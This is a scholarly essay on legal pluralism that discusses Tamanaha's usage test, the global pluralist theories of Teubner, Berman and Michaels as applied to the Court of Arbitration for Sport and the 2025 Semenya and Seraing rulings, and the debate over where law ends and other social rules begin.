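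This answer is convincing when the groups are clearly separate, but less helpful within one group. Tamanaha lets researchers draw the boundaries of a social arena to suit their purposes, so researchers studying the courthouse in Yap might find only American-style law, while those studying a village would find custom. Within the village, a chief and a person of low caste might disagree about whether the rules of rank are law or merely something powerful people enforce. Flores doubts that recognition will always be as clear and widely shared as Tamanaha suggests. In *Learning and Living Legal Pluralism*, a review in Frontiers of Socio-Legal Studies, Jiří Přibáň is surprised by how little attention the 2021 book gives to structures of power.

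Tamanaha has a partial reply. Calling something "law" claims authority for it, so people use the label sparingly, and there will usually be only a few candidates to argue about. He also thinks it is worth investigating why a group calls only some institutions law, and suggests that power may be one reason. But studying the role of power does not settle whose view to accept when the chief and the low-caste villager disagree.

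The test also limits how reformers can use the word "law". Flores points out that Latin American pluralists often call a practice "law" to raise its standing, because most people do not call it that. On Tamanaha's test, the rules of the squatter settlement Santos studied count as law if the residents regarded them as law, regardless of Santos's own opinion.

### Translating "law"

A researcher who identifies law by what people call law has to know which words to look for in other languages. Tamanaha replies that every classical and contemporary language has a translation of "law", and that many have several. Latin has *ius* and *lex*, and German has *Recht* and *Gesetz*. He counts as law whatever people identify by any of these words. He says that trade, migration and colonial rule have spread ideas of state law, customary law and international law so widely that they are familiar in every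 society today.

A dictionary can give another language's word for "law" without settling what that word covers. The German *Recht*, for example, also means a right. *Recognizing Legal Pluralism* (Noritake, 2006) examines a dispute in Yap over an area of sea, in which the people involved spoke of *yalen*. Noritake explains *yalen* as the network of social relationships that people's everyday practices both form and reflect. On this account it is much broader than the English "law", so translating it as "law" would bring back the overinclusiveness that Tamanaha wanted to avoid. Tamanaha's report that the Yapese considered their customs law may be accurate, but it rests on a judgement about translation as well as on Yapese usage.

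Use of the word "law" cannot be the whole test, because the official rules of cricket are called "Laws" and nobody thinks they are legal rules. Tamanaha can answer that people must also *treat* the rules as law in their practices, as his 2000 definition requires. That would also help with societies that had no such word before outsiders arrived, because their practices could show that they had law. But the researcher would then need to know which practices amount to treating something as law. These might include settling disputes in front of an elder or paying compensation for an injury. Any such list describes law's form or function, and Tamanaha's rough starting sense of law would then partly serve as the definition he rejected.

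### When groups disagree

Tamanaha accepts that people may identify law in incompatible ways. In 2017 the Islamic Council of Europe published a *fatwa*, a religious legal opinion, which held that a civil court's divorce at the wife's request does not end an Islamic marriage. According to the fatwa, a woman divorced this way is still married under Islamic law and would be committing a crime under that law if she remarried. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that an Islamic marriage ceremony was a "non-marriage" under English law.

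On Tamanaha's account, both are law because each has a community that regards it as law, and neither loses that status because the other does not recognise it. This is the right result for someone describing the woman's situation, since she has to deal with both. The account does not settle which rule a judge should apply, but Tamanaha says it was never supposed to. Judges choose between competing laws using their own system's rules on validity and conflicts of laws, and seldom ask what law is in general.

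Disagreement within a community is harder for Tamanaha to deal with. The parties to the dispute that Noritake studied had different ideas of how the state's law related to *yalen*, and Noritake concludes that there were several "realities" of legal pluralism in Yap. People can agree that two bodies of law exist and disagree about how they are connected, so this does not contradict Tamanaha's claim that Yapese custom is law. But it suggests that the collective view he relies on may be less uniform than his description of Yap implies. He sets no threshold for how many people must recognise something as law before the recognition is collective.

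### Whether usage repeats the state's claims

States teach people that law comes from parliaments and courts. If most citizens believe this, a researcher who asks them what law is may hear only the state's view, and the test would then confirm legal centralism on the basis of popular opinion.

Tamanaha replies that states have never fully persuaded people of this. Māori communities continued to live under their own law after Chief Justice Prendergast declared that no such law existed. Several American states forbid their courts to recognise religious law, but rabbinical tribunals there and the people who use them still regard the tribunals' decisions as Jewish law. Some sharia councils in Britain have been reluctant to accept formal recognition from the state, which they consider "un-Islamic". He adds that state law has no firmer foundation, because it too is law only as long as people collectively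 recognise it.

These examples show that what people call law can contradict what the state calls law, but states have influenced some of the usage Tamanaha relies on. He says that colonial rule entrenched the notion of customary law in many societies, and Yap's constitution now refers to custom and tradition. A villager who calls the elders' rules "customary law" may be repeating a term that an official introduced.

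In a city like New York, people outside religious communities also mostly use the word "law" to mean state law. Tamanaha's approach therefore excludes gift-giving in the dress trade and the code of the diamond dealers' club, which Griffiths's definition counts as law, because the people who live by them generally do not call them law. That leaves state law, international law, religious law and the law of indigenous peoples, which is the list many lawyers unfamiliar with legal pluralism would have given.

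## Global legal pluralism beyond the state

In the 1990s, lawyers began to apply the idea of legal pluralism to rules that cross borders. They wrote more about arbitration between merchants, international sports tribunals, technical standards and European Union law than about villages and neighbourhoods. They called the subject global or transnational legal pluralism.

Merchants' arbitration was a favourite example. Suppose a Brazilian exporter sells machinery to a Korean buyer and neither trusts the other's courts. Their contract requires three arbitrators in Paris to decide any dispute under general principles of international trade instead of any country's law. The arbitrators may draw those principles from trade custom or from the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a set of model rules that no legislature enacted. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner can ask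 courts in most countries to enforce the award under the New York Convention of 1958.

Some scholars conclude that trade has its own law, the *lex mercatoria* or law merchant, independent of any state. Others reply that it is state law, because national law gives the parties their freedom of contract and national courts enforce arbitral awards. Ralf Michaels, in *The True Lex Mercatoria*, rejects the choice between the two. He thinks a law merchant independent of states is possible in theory, but that the one merchants actually use combines state and non-state rules.

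Private bodies also write many technical standards. The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation founded in 1918, accredits standards that other private organisations draft for electrical equipment, chemicals and much else. State regulators then adopt many of these standards. Tamanaha explains in *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law’s Foundations* that governments lack the capacity to write all these rules themselves. Private firms sometimes also apply state law. When he wrote in 2021, Google had decided more than 845,000 requests under the EU's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a search engine to remove links about them.

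EU law is a different kind of example, since states created it by treaty and officials apply it. The pluralism here concerns which court has final authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union holds that EU law prevails over national law, but some national constitutional courts, including Germany's, reserve the right to refuse to apply it in certain cases, and no higher court can settle the disagreement.

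Anthropologists had mostly wanted to describe how people live under several laws. The lawyers who took up the idea wanted to know what a judge or arbitrator should do when several bodies of rules apply to one dispute. They still had to decide which rules were law, and three of them, Gunther Teubner, Paul Schiff Berman and Michaels, proposed very different ways to do so. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland, is a good case for comparing these approaches.

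### How athletes come before a private court

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) hears appeals against the decisions of sports federations. One of these is FIFA, the private association that governs world football and has more than 200 national associations as members. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Royal Football Club Seraing SA v Fédération internationale de football association (FIFA)* (2025), the statutes require each association to obey FIFA's rules, accept the jurisdiction of CAS, and make its leagues, clubs and players do the same. None of them may go to an ordinary court unless FIFA's regulations or binding law provide for it, and the associations must punish anyone who breaks this rule. CAS decides football cases primarily under FIFA's regulations and additionally under Swiss law.

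The South African runner Caster Semenya, Olympic 800 metres champion in 2012 and 2016, came before CAS under a similar rule in athletics. In 2018 the international athletics federation, a private association in Monaco now called World Athletics, issued new rules for women with certain differences of sex development. To run in women's international races between 400 metres and a mile, they had to bring their natural testosterone below a fixed limit for six months and then keep it there. Semenya had taken hormones to comply with an earlier limit, reported serious side effects, and refused to take them again.

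Semenya asked CAS to strike down the federation's testosterone rules, arguing that they conflicted with higher ones, including the federation's constitution, the Olympic Charter and the law of Monaco. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Semenya v. Switzerland* (2025), the panel applied the federation's constitution and rules and the Olympic Charter, and used Monaco's law only where necessary. In 2019 the panel found that the rules discriminated against athletes like Semenya but were a necessary, reasonable and proportionate way to keep women's races fair.

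CAS does not always side with the federations. In 2015 it suspended the earlier testosterone rules in a case brought by the Indian sprinter Dutee Chand, because the federation had not proved that high testosterone gave women a large enough advantage to justify excluding them. The panel gave the federation two years to produce better evidence, or the rules would be void.

### Teubner and the legal/illegal distinction

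Teubner, a German legal sociologist, argued in articles published in 1992 and 1997 that law exists wherever people communicate using the distinction between legal and illegal. He drew on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described society as consisting of communications, not people. In Luhmann's account, communications in modern society form separate systems, each with its own pair of opposites, or code. The economy's code is payment or non-payment, and the mass media's is information or non-information.

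People cannot tell from a code alone what to do, so lawyers and judges build up statements about when each side of it applies, such as "a ban is illegal if the federation cannot prove the advantage". Luhmann called these statements programs. Each new decision refers to earlier ones and adds material for later ones, so law develops from its own communications.

The legal/illegal code by which Teubner identifies law does not refer to a state. His 1997 article "Global Bukowina", named after the province where Ehrlich had taught, argues that global law also grows far from any political centre. Ehrlich had found living law in families and villages, whereas Teubner looked to specialised trades and organisations. His main example was the law merchant, in which a contract can appoint the arbitrators who later decide whether that contract is valid. The reasoning is circular, but Teubner thought this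 did no harm in practice, because the arbitrators' decisions give the parties something outside the contract to rely on.

On this theory, CAS clearly applies law. Semenya and the federation argued about whether a rule was valid under higher rules, and this did not need any state's approval to count as legal argument. The theory excludes bargaining power, calculations of profit, habit and mere moral disapproval. Gift-giving in the New York dress trade therefore does not count as law, because no one would have called it illegal for a contractor to stop.

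Tamanaha tested the theory on an invented conversation. Two people with inside knowledge of a takeover discuss buying shares. One says that buying would be illegal, but the risk of prosecution is small and the profit would be large. The other replies that it would be both illegal and immoral. Tamanaha complained that the theory makes a simple conversation complicated and leaves it unclear which system some of the sentences belong to. It also seems to count private talk as part of the law, yet it leaves out physical force, which he considers central to state law, because force is not communication.

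*Using Systems Theory to Study Legal Pluralism* (2012) defends Teubner's view of the conversation, arguing that it becomes part of the legal system only if it is taken up there, for example when a court treats it as evidence of a conspiracy. The speaker who weighs prison against profit is making an economic calculation, because the size of the profit does not affect whether the purchase is illegal.

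This answers the complaint about private talk, but if a communication is legal only when a legal system treats it as its own, an observer must already know which systems are legal. CAS is an easy case because its arbitrators write and cite awards much as judges write and cite judgments. A football referee is a harder case, because commentators call a bad tackle "illegal" and the referee applies settled rules about which tackles are illegal. Teubner would have to explain why "illegal" is used differently here.

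### Berman's norm-making communities

Berman, an American law professor, thinks that legal pluralists do not need to define law. In *Global Legal Pluralism*, Berman (2007) starts by observing that law is more than a sovereign's commands, and he describes it as something people constantly construct through contests between norms. He draws on the legal scholar Robert Cover, who wrote in 1983 that "We inhabit a *nomos*", a normative universe. Cover thought that communities create their own legal meanings and that a judge who picks one suppresses the others.

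The communities Berman has in mind include religious institutions, bodies that set industry standards, arbitral panels and university tenure committees. He has also found law in families and in the way strangers wait in line. His main interest is in what officials should do when the norms of several communities apply to the same act. One common answer is that the state where the act occurred should impose its own law, and another is that everyone should adopt a single universal rule. Berman prefers procedures that let communities influence one another without settling for good which of them is supreme:

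- An international court can allow each state some leeway, called a margin of appreciation, in how it respects a right.
- A state can give a religious or ethnic group limited autonomy over certain matters.
- Two tribunals can have jurisdiction over the same dispute, so that each has to take account of the other.
- A court can give effect to another community's decision unless it has a strong reason to refuse.

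His approach has limits, since he does not extend this accommodation to illiberal values.

On Berman's account, CAS makes law simply because it is an arbitral panel with norms to apply. He would ask how other institutions should treat its decisions. A court following his advice would give weight to CAS's expertise in sport but keep the power to hear an athlete's objections. This is sensible, but it does not specify how much weight the court should give, which Semenya and the Swiss government later disagreed about. "Community" is also an odd word for the relationship between an athlete and a federation, because people can usually leave a church or a trade association and worship or trade elsewhere, but no rival body organises world athletics.

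Tamanaha objects that Berman does rely on a definition of law, under which almost any group that produces norms produces law, and that leaving it unstated shields it from criticism. He also doubts that the theory is useful, because judges already have rules for such conflicts and few of them would benefit from classifying the norms of queuing for a bar as law.

Berman has conceded much of the point about definition. In the *Oxford Handbook of Global Legal Pluralism* (2020), which he edited, he wrote that because pluralists take such a broad view of law, their subject "is perhaps not properly considered 'legal' either". Tamanaha regards this as an admission of confusion. But Berman's procedures could manage conflicts between norms of any kind, so he could keep the procedures without calling all the norms law. He would then need another reason why a court should respect a rabbinical tribunal's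 decision more than a tenure committee's. The complaint about usefulness is less persuasive, because courts and governments were using most of these procedures before Berman recommended them.

### Michaels on recognition by other legal orders

Michaels, a specialist in the conflict of laws, added tertiary rules to Hart's primary and secondary rules. Tertiary rules govern how a legal order deals with others. For example, a Belgian rule tells judges when to apply French law to a marriage. Michaels also holds that a legal order needs recognition from another legal order. He compares this with international law, in which a new state needs recognition from existing ones.

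A body of rules is therefore law only in relation to the legal orders that recognise it, not in general. Michaels applies this requirement of recognition to states too, but they meet it easily because each has rules for applying the law of the others. The requirement excludes effective custom that no other legal order recognises, as well as informal norms like those of the Shasta County ranchers.

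FIFA's statutes contain tertiary rules, including one on how CAS should combine FIFA's regulations with Swiss law and one on when a dispute may go to an ordinary court. Recognition by other legal systems is less certain. Swiss law treats CAS awards as binding, but it treats other arbitral awards the same way. Tamanaha argues that when American courts enforce a rabbinical tribunal's award as arbitration, they are giving effect to a contract, not recognising Jewish law as a legal system. If the same is true of sport, then on Michaels's theory CAS does not apply law. However, the Court of Justice refers to the "legal autonomy" of international sports associations, which is some evidence of recognition.

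The most important of Tamanaha's three objections to Michaels's theory is that a legal order can work well for centuries without outside recognition. In the 1992 Australian case *Mabo*, the judges asked whether Aboriginal customary rights had existed before the British arrived, but Michaels's theory implies that no such law existed until the judges recognised it.

He also objects that the theory lets one legal order give another the status of law and take it away. Māori law would have become law when colonial statutes recognised it, stopped being law when the courts and later statutes withdrew recognition, and become law again in recent decades.

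The third objection, a logical one, is that tertiary rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for one order to be law for another. Order A is not law for order B if B refuses to recognise it, even if A has tertiary rules, and A is law for B if B recognises it, even if A has none. Only recognition matters. Tamanaha suggests that Michaels should have made recognition a condition for the existence of a legal system, as Hart did with general obedience to the primary rules.

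Michaels could accept this correction and lose little, since the central idea of his theory is recognition. He could also say that recognition need not come from a state, so two Māori tribes that respected each other's customs would each have had law before any European arrived. This reply helps with the Māori, but an isolated people would still have no law under his theory. He could answer the objection about law switching on and off by saying that he is only describing what counts as law for a particular court. But he wrote that recognition is "constitutive for the identity of law as law", which is a much stronger claim, and the Australian example counts against it.

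Tamanaha allows that the theory might suit transnational law better than it suits custom. In the summer of 2025, two European courts ruled on how far states may accept awards of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) without examining them.

### The Semenya and Seraing rulings

Semenya had appealed from CAS to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which can set aside an international award only on a few grounds. The relevant ground was conflict with public policy. The court interprets this ground so narrowly that it had overturned only one award on it, according to Haynes (2026) in *Semenya v. Switzerland. Application No. 10934/21*. The court upheld the award against Semenya in 2020.

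She then brought a case against Switzerland at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2023 a panel found, by four votes to three, that Switzerland had violated her right not to suffer discrimination. Switzerland asked for a rehearing by the court's Grand Chamber, which gave its judgment on 10 July 2025. By 13 votes to 4, it declined to consider the complaints about discrimination and private life, holding that they had no sufficient link with Switzerland because Semenya was South African and the rules came from Monaco. Her appeal to a Swiss court did create a link for her complaint that she had been denied a fair hearing, and she won on that point by 15 votes to 2.

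The majority reasoned that the federation had forced her to use CAS and that the dispute concerned fundamental rights, including bodily integrity and dignity. The Swiss court therefore had to examine the award with particular rigour, and it had not. Haynes describes four failings:

- CAS had left open whether athletes could in practice stay below the limit of 5 nanomoles per litre. Semenya's own level had varied between 0.5 and 7.85. The Swiss court did not pursue the point.
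- CAS had doubts about the evidence for including some of the races and had invited the federation to consider waiting for more. The Swiss court said only that this was compatible with public policy.
- An athlete's sudden absence from international races could reveal her medical condition. CAS called this probably inevitable, and the Swiss court did not examine that reasoning closely.
- On human dignity, the Swiss court considered what the rules were for instead of what they did to Semenya.

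The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the testosterone rules themselves were lawful.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a dispute over the sale of rights to income from football players. In 2015 the Belgian club RFC Seraing sold a Maltese company, Doyen, 30% of its "economic rights" in three players for €300,000. Doyen would receive a share of the income if, for example, another club bought one of them. A second contract gave it 25% of the rights in a fourth player for €50,000. FIFA, which had banned such deals, fined the club 150,000 Swiss francs and barred it from registering players for four registration periods. The club lost at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) and in the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, and then argued in Belgium that FIFA's ban violated EU law. The Belgian courts held that the CAS award was final.

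On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Belgium could not treat the award as final on those terms. When a dispute concerns sport as an economic activity in the EU, a court of a member state must first be able to check the award against EU public policy, which includes competition law and free movement. National judges may rely on the facts that CAS found, but they must examine for themselves how it interpreted and applied these rules. They must also be able to suspend a sanction while the case continues, and must disregard any federation rule that prevents this. The Court accepted that federations may have good reasons for requiring arbitration, such as treating disputes in a sport uniformly, but it did not accept that this could deprive clubs and athletes of their rights under EU law.

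Neither judgment ended the underlying dispute. *Seraing* went back to the Belgian Court of Cassation. Semenya was awarded €80,000, a sum that Verfassungsblog's *The Finish Line of Caster Semenya's Judicial Marathon* considers small compared with the prizes and sponsorship she had lost. The Sports Examiner reported in July 2025 that World Athletics was moving from testosterone limits to a compulsory cheek-swab test.

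Commentators disagree about who won. The Sports Examiner called *Semenya* a "critical win" for CAS because the Strasbourg judges did not change the short list of grounds for a Swiss appeal. Haynes expects closer scrutiny of awards but objects that athletes from outside Europe still have nowhere to take a discrimination claim, since CAS has exclusive jurisdiction and Strasbourg will hear only their procedural complaints. Dupont-Hissel, the Belgian club's law firm, wrote in *Judgment of the CJEU in the case of RFC Seraing v FIFA* that awards from compulsory sports arbitration have no final effect in the EU. That overstates the ruling, because an award can become final once a national court has properly reviewed it.

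Some arbitration specialists think even this goes too far. Courts normally review an award when someone asks them to set it aside or enforce it, and Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that the judgment invites them to intervene in other proceedings too. The Court of Justice did not go as far as its adviser, the Advocate General, who had recommended that courts in member states be able to set aside sports awards directly.

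For Teubner, the rulings would not affect whether CAS applies law, because its arbitrators still decide what is legal and illegal. Berman could welcome them, since they let several courts examine one dispute while leaving CAS in charge of most of it. Michaels's theory describes the new position most precisely. An award can bind a club in Switzerland but not yet in Belgium, where recognition now depends on a review. But the theory explains little about how FIFA's rules work inside football, where the Belgian association, as a member of FIFA, still has to make its clubs follow them.

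### One field or three

In *Global Legal Pluralism*, Michaels presents global legal pluralism as a continuation of the older work. He argues that globalisation confronts lawyers with challenges that pluralists had already described: there are many legal orders that cannot be reduced to one, state law exists alongside other law, and no higher authority stands above them all. He shows that scholars of comparative law, international law, EU law and the conflict of laws had slowly begun to adopt pluralist ideas.

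Tamanaha replies that there are three paradigms of legal pluralism, which share little except the name. Postcolonial pluralism is mainly the work of anthropologists, who study what happens when state law coexists with custom and religion. Sociological pluralism was Griffiths's project, and he himself distinguished it from the "weak" pluralism of the former colonies. Global pluralism is the work of academic lawyers, who want to coordinate courts and regulators.

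Tamanaha's main contrast is between diversity and multiplicity. Yap had diversity, because the chiefs and the American judges differed in their language, their procedure and their idea of what settling a dispute was for. The bodies that global pluralists study have multiplicity, because they are numerous but much more alike. A CAS panel and a Swiss judge, for example, both work from written rules, hear lawyers, give reasons and ask whether a measure is proportionate. Tamanaha advises global pluralists to stop building on Ehrlich, Moore and Griffiths, and to call their subject "transnational legal and regulatory pluralism". They could then study a food standard without having to prove that it is law.

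The contrast is useful, but the three paradigms are not as separate as Tamanaha claims. He names Teubner and Santos as early theorists of transnational pluralism and admits that both were sociological in orientation. Santos's comparison of laws with maps covered a factory's code and the rules of world trade in one scheme. Bernstein's diamond dealers are also hard to place, because they are a close-knit trade of the kind Moore studied but put pressure on defaulters across borders. In Tamanaha's example of a dispute over a dead man's land, the brothers rely on custom and a UN declaration together, so anyone studying the dispute would need to know about both.

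The features Michaels lists are real but very general. The courts of France and Belgium also belong to separate legal orders with no world government above them, and few people would call that a discovery of legal pluralism. Sharing such general features does not show that findings about one setting hold in another. Moore found that people in the dress trade bargained with legal rights they never enforced. Football clubs may do the same with their right to appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, but a researcher would have to ask them.

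## Where law stops and other social rules begin

In a 1988 review of a decade of work on unofficial legal orders, Merry asked, "Where do we stop speaking of law and find ourselves simply describing social life?" She thought pluralists had been right to attack legal centralism, but that once they had won that argument, calling every form of ordering outside the state "law" only "confounds the analysis". She found no agreement on where the boundary should go.

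Lawyers had seldom needed to look for a boundary between law and other social rules because, as Woodman explains, most jurists' definitions relied on the state, openly or tacitly, to mark it. Pluralists stopped relying on the state and then needed some other way to tell a legal rule from a rule of good manners. Their critics say they never found one. The objection, usually called overinclusiveness, is that a definition of law wide enough to include non-state law also includes manners, morals and the rules of queuing.

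### Malinowski and obligation without courts

The difficulty of separating law from other social rules is older than the term "legal pluralism". The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski lived in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, during the First World War. The islanders had no police, no written code and nothing a European would have called a court. Many Europeans supposed that people in such societies followed custom automatically or out of superstition.

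In *Crime and Custom in Savage Society* (1926), Malinowski argued that the islanders kept their obligations for more ordinary reasons. Men in fishing villages had partners inland who brought them yams and had to be repaid with fish. Each side needed the other's food, especially for feasts, and the exchange took place in public, so a man who failed to repay risked his supply of yams and his reputation.

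Malinowski defined law as the rules that people regard as one person's obligations and another person's "rightful claims", backed by "a definite social machinery of binding force". He meant this definition to separate law from etiquette, the rules of games and the know-how of gardening or canoe-building. But the machinery he described consisted mostly of mutual dependence and publicity, which also enforce some etiquette, such as returning dinner invitations. A couple who accept three dinners and never give one will stop being invited, and their hosts will feel wronged.

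Many later writers, including Moore, noticed the problem. Tamanaha called it the "Malinowski problem" in his 1993 article. Woodman quotes Tamanaha's warning that any attempt to define non-state law "slippery slides to the conclusion that all forms of social control are law". Tamanaha thought this was fatal to legal pluralism, because nobody can count the legal orders in a place without knowing what a legal order is.

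Yams and fish are a livelihood, unlike dinners, but this difference doesn't help much to define law, since importance comes in degrees and much state law concerns trivial things such as where to park.

### Self-regulation and institutions

Griffiths defined law as self-regulation and so inherited Malinowski's difficulty. As Woodman observes, this definition includes etiquette and fashion unless it is qualified. Suppose the staff of a small office make fun of anyone who wears a suit, and everyone soon stops wearing one. The staff have made a rule and induced people to follow it, so the unqualified definition would count the rule as law.

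Other scholars tried to exclude manners from law by requiring some kind of institution. The anthropologist Paul Bohannan started from Malinowski's binding obligations and added that a society must have "reinstitutionalized" them. An obligation, such as a man's duty to help his wife's parents with their harvest, exists first in ordinary life. It becomes law when a separate legal institution restates it to deal with breaches, as when elders hear the parents' complaint and say how many days' work he owes. On this definition, returning a dinner invitation is not a legal duty, because no legal institution hears complaints from hosts who are not invited back.

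Galanter drew on Hart's idea that some rules are about other rules. He proposed to exclude from law any regulation whose norms and sanctions were too little "differentiated", or separated, from the rest of social life, and he openly let researchers decide how much differentiation to require for their purposes. This makes the boundary a feature of the study rather than the society. Two researchers could agree about everything that happened in a factory and still report different numbers of legal orders there.

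The Italian jurist Santi Romano had reached an institutional definition much earlier. In *L'ordinamento giuridico* (1918), he argued that every organised institution is a legal order and that rules are legal because they belong to one. The state and the Catholic Church are both such institutions. Romano accepted that criminal societies qualify too, noting that some have their own lawmakers, tribunals and agents who carry out punishments. The state rightly treats these societies as illegal, but he thought that denying they had their own legal order was a moral judgement about them.

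These institutional definitions exclude manners, but they also admit organisations that hardly anyone thinks of as having law. Merry mentions factories, corporations and universities with written codes, tribunals and security forces, and private police whose uniforms imitate those of real police. A sports league that suspends a player after a hearing easily qualifies. This is especially awkward for pluralists, because anthropologists had wanted to show that peoples without a state have law, and the institutional definitions apply most clearly to the organisations that most resemble a state.

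### Six orders under four tests

The table compares four tests for whether a group has law. "Self-regulation" is Griffiths's 1986 definition. "Secondary rules" means that the group has a settled way to identify, change and apply its rules. "State recognition" means that the state's courts or statutes give the rules effect. "Local usage", Tamanaha's test, means that the people concerned collectively regard the rules as law.

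| Order | Self-regulation | Secondary rules | State recognition | Local usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village elders' court | Yes | Disputed | Depends on the country | Usually yes |
| Religious tribunal | Yes | Mostly yes | Depends on the country | Yes, among believers |
| Traders' association | Yes | Yes | Only as a contract | Usually no |
| University | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Criminal gang | Yes | Depends on the gang | No | Disputed |
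| Queue | Yes | Usually no | No | No |

The elders' court is the hardest case under the test of secondary rules. Elders who hear complaints in a settled way have a rule of adjudication, but many villages have no procedure for repealing a custom. Customs change anyway. In Lagos, families began dividing property equally among a man's children instead of among his wives' branches, without any assembly voting for it. Such a village passes Hart's test if it is enough that people can tell when a custom has changed, but fails if the test requires a power to change rules deliberately.

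Religious tribunals raise a similar doubt, since no one can amend a divine command. But scholars and judges reinterpret such commands, and believers generally know whose interpretation counts, so most of these tribunals meet the test better than the elders. Whether the state recognises them depends on the country. An Israeli rabbinical court has jurisdiction over marriage under a statute, whereas a rabbinical tribunal in London can get an award enforced only because both parties agreed to arbitrate.

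It is doubtful whether the rules of traders and universities have state recognition. New York's courts will generally enforce an award of the diamond dealers' arbitrators, and a student can often sue a university that has broken its own disciplinary rules. But states enforce almost any lawful agreement. If enforcement counted as recognition, two people who signed a lease would have a legal order of their own, and this test would also be overinclusive.

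A definition of law based on the state also depends on rules about who holds office. The sociologist Donald Black defined law as "governmental social control", which he wanted to identify from officials' behaviour without mentioning rules. A reviewer, van Maanen, replied that "not everyone with a policeman's hat on his head is a policeman". Without knowing the rules about who holds office, an observer can't tell which behaviour is governmental.

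Gangs vary more than any other order in the table. In some, the rules are whatever the leader wants that day. Others have ranks, an initiation and a council that tries members accused of informing. Gang members usually call their rules a code, but the elite of Russia's prison underworld call themselves *vory v zakone*, "thieves in law". The "law" is their own, and they hold meetings to judge thieves who break it. Tamanaha could treat the word as a figure of speech, as in the "Laws" of cricket, or accept that for this group it is law. His test requires him to find out how the thieves treat their rules, not just what they call them.

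Even a queue can have the beginnings of secondary rules. People waiting for a bus share a rule against pushing in, and they enforce it with glares and complaints. In an overnight queue for concert tickets, someone may also keep a numbered list, call the roll every few hours and decide what happens to those who were asleep. The list identifies who is entitled to a place, and its keeper settles disputes.

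The self-regulation test gives the same result for all six rows, so it cannot distinguish them. The secondary rules test separates the bus queue from the university, but it also makes the university a clearer case of law than the village. Under the state recognition test, the same tribunal counts as law on one side of a border but not on the other. Only the local usage test comes close to the list most people would give without any theory, which includes elders and religious tribunals and excludes the rest. This is unsurprising because the test relies on what people already call law.

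### Why Griffiths gave up the word "law"

Griffiths first replied to the charge of overinclusiveness that law is a matter of degree. In a 1984 article, he argued that all social control is "more or less legal". Glares in a queue would then be very slightly legal, and a supreme court's judgments would be highly legal. This removes the need to find a boundary between law and other social control, but it also means that the word "legal" distinguishes little. By 2006 he had concluded that sociologists should stop using "law" as a theoretical term and speak of "normative pluralism" instead of "legal pluralism".

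Griffiths (2017) argues in *What is sociology of law?* that a science is defined by its question. Lawyers ask what the rule is and how it applies, so they have to know which rules are legal. Sociologists ask when and why people follow rules. That question is the same for tax codes and table manners, so they do not need to separate legal rules from other rules first.

The essay then goes through twelve definitions of law, from Ehrlich's to Black's. Each defines law as a part of something more general, usually social control, distinguished by a single criterion, such as authority, specialised staff or the state. Griffiths calls these definitions "taxonomic" because they resemble a biologist's division of a genus into species.

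His main example is a 1954 study by Richard Schwartz of two farming settlements in Israel. One was a *moshav*, where families farmed separately and a Judicial Committee heard disputes between members. The other was a *kvutza*, where people worked and ate together and relied on public opinion. Schwartz defined legal control as control by "specialized functionaries", and so found it only in the *moshav*. He wanted to explain why one settlement developed law and the other did not.

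Griffiths thinks "specialized" was the wrong word. The members of the Judicial Committee were farmers with no training in judging. They differed from the rest of the group because only they could decide disputes, and only at set times and by set procedures. He prefers to say that the group had differentiated its social control, meaning that its rules created distinct roles for the task. He compares a school where teachers keep order in the corridors as they pass through with one that hires security guards to do it.

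On this reading, the contrast between the settlements weakens, because the *kvutza* had a General Assembly that could expel a member, the most severe penalty available. Almost every adult belonged to the Assembly, but they could expel someone only when they met as that body. Schwartz had set out to explain why only one settlement had legal control, but by his own definition both had it, to different degrees.

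Griffiths draws several objections from this to taxonomic definitions in general:

- The scale of differentiation has no natural break comparable to the freezing point of water. Anyone who picks a point and calls everything beyond it law is choosing arbitrarily, and usually picks the point that suits the law of their own society.
- A cut-off groups unlike things together. Schwartz's definition put the *moshav* with the State of Israel, and the well-organised *kvutza* with the passengers on a cruise ship. The two settlements had far more in common with each other.
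- Where social life varies continuously, theories about it should use continuous variables. A theory about "law" and "not law" throws away most of the information.

He also considers the word "law" a handicap because it carries ideas about how people ought to maintain order, and a sociologist cannot get rid of those ideas by redefining it. A researcher who instead used whatever each society calls law would learn that the category matters to those people, but would still lack a single category to compare across societies.

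Griffiths instead proposes a scale that runs from facial expressions and pointed silences up to the legislatures and courts of a modern state. He places the older definitions of law along it, with those of Ehrlich and Malinowski near the bottom, Pospisil's further up and Black's at the top. This makes their findings comparable, because each scholar was studying a different part of the same scale.

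The scale is meant to improve explanations as well as definitions. One of Black's propositions is that people in close relationships make little use of law against each other. Griffiths restates this as a matter of degree, so that the greater the social distance between people, the more differentiated the control. In this form, the proposition covers the difference between the two Israeli settlements as well as the difference between a village and a state. It also applies to traders, from local merchants who meet every day to multinational companies. Griffiths concludes that the phrase "legal pluralism" is redundant because groups that exercise control overlap nearly everywhere.

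The attack on Schwartz succeeds, and it would work against most definitions that rely on one yes-or-no criterion. The general argument against cut-offs is weaker, because many useful categories divide a continuous scale at a somewhat arbitrary point. Doctors, for example, diagnose high blood pressure above a set figure, though nothing special happens at that figure. A cut-off is a mistake only if it hinders the explanation someone wants, as Schwartz's did.

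Griffiths also keeps more of the old concept of law than his conclusion suggests. He defines differentiation by the presence of secondary rules, or rules about rules, that create distinct roles, so he uses the feature that marked off a legal system for Hart as the measure on his scale. He gave up the boundary and, officially, the word "law", but he still calls the result a "non-taxonomic concept of law".

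### Keeping the word without the boundary

Woodman considered the same facts but kept the word "law". He argues that if no line divides the field of social control, then law is a continuum running from the clearest cases of state law to the loosest informal pressure. He admits that this is inconvenient, but says that inventing a line that matches no difference in the facts would be unscientific. He makes the same point against Tamanaha's 1993 argument, objecting that the boundary of state law is not the right one merely because it is the only sharp one available.

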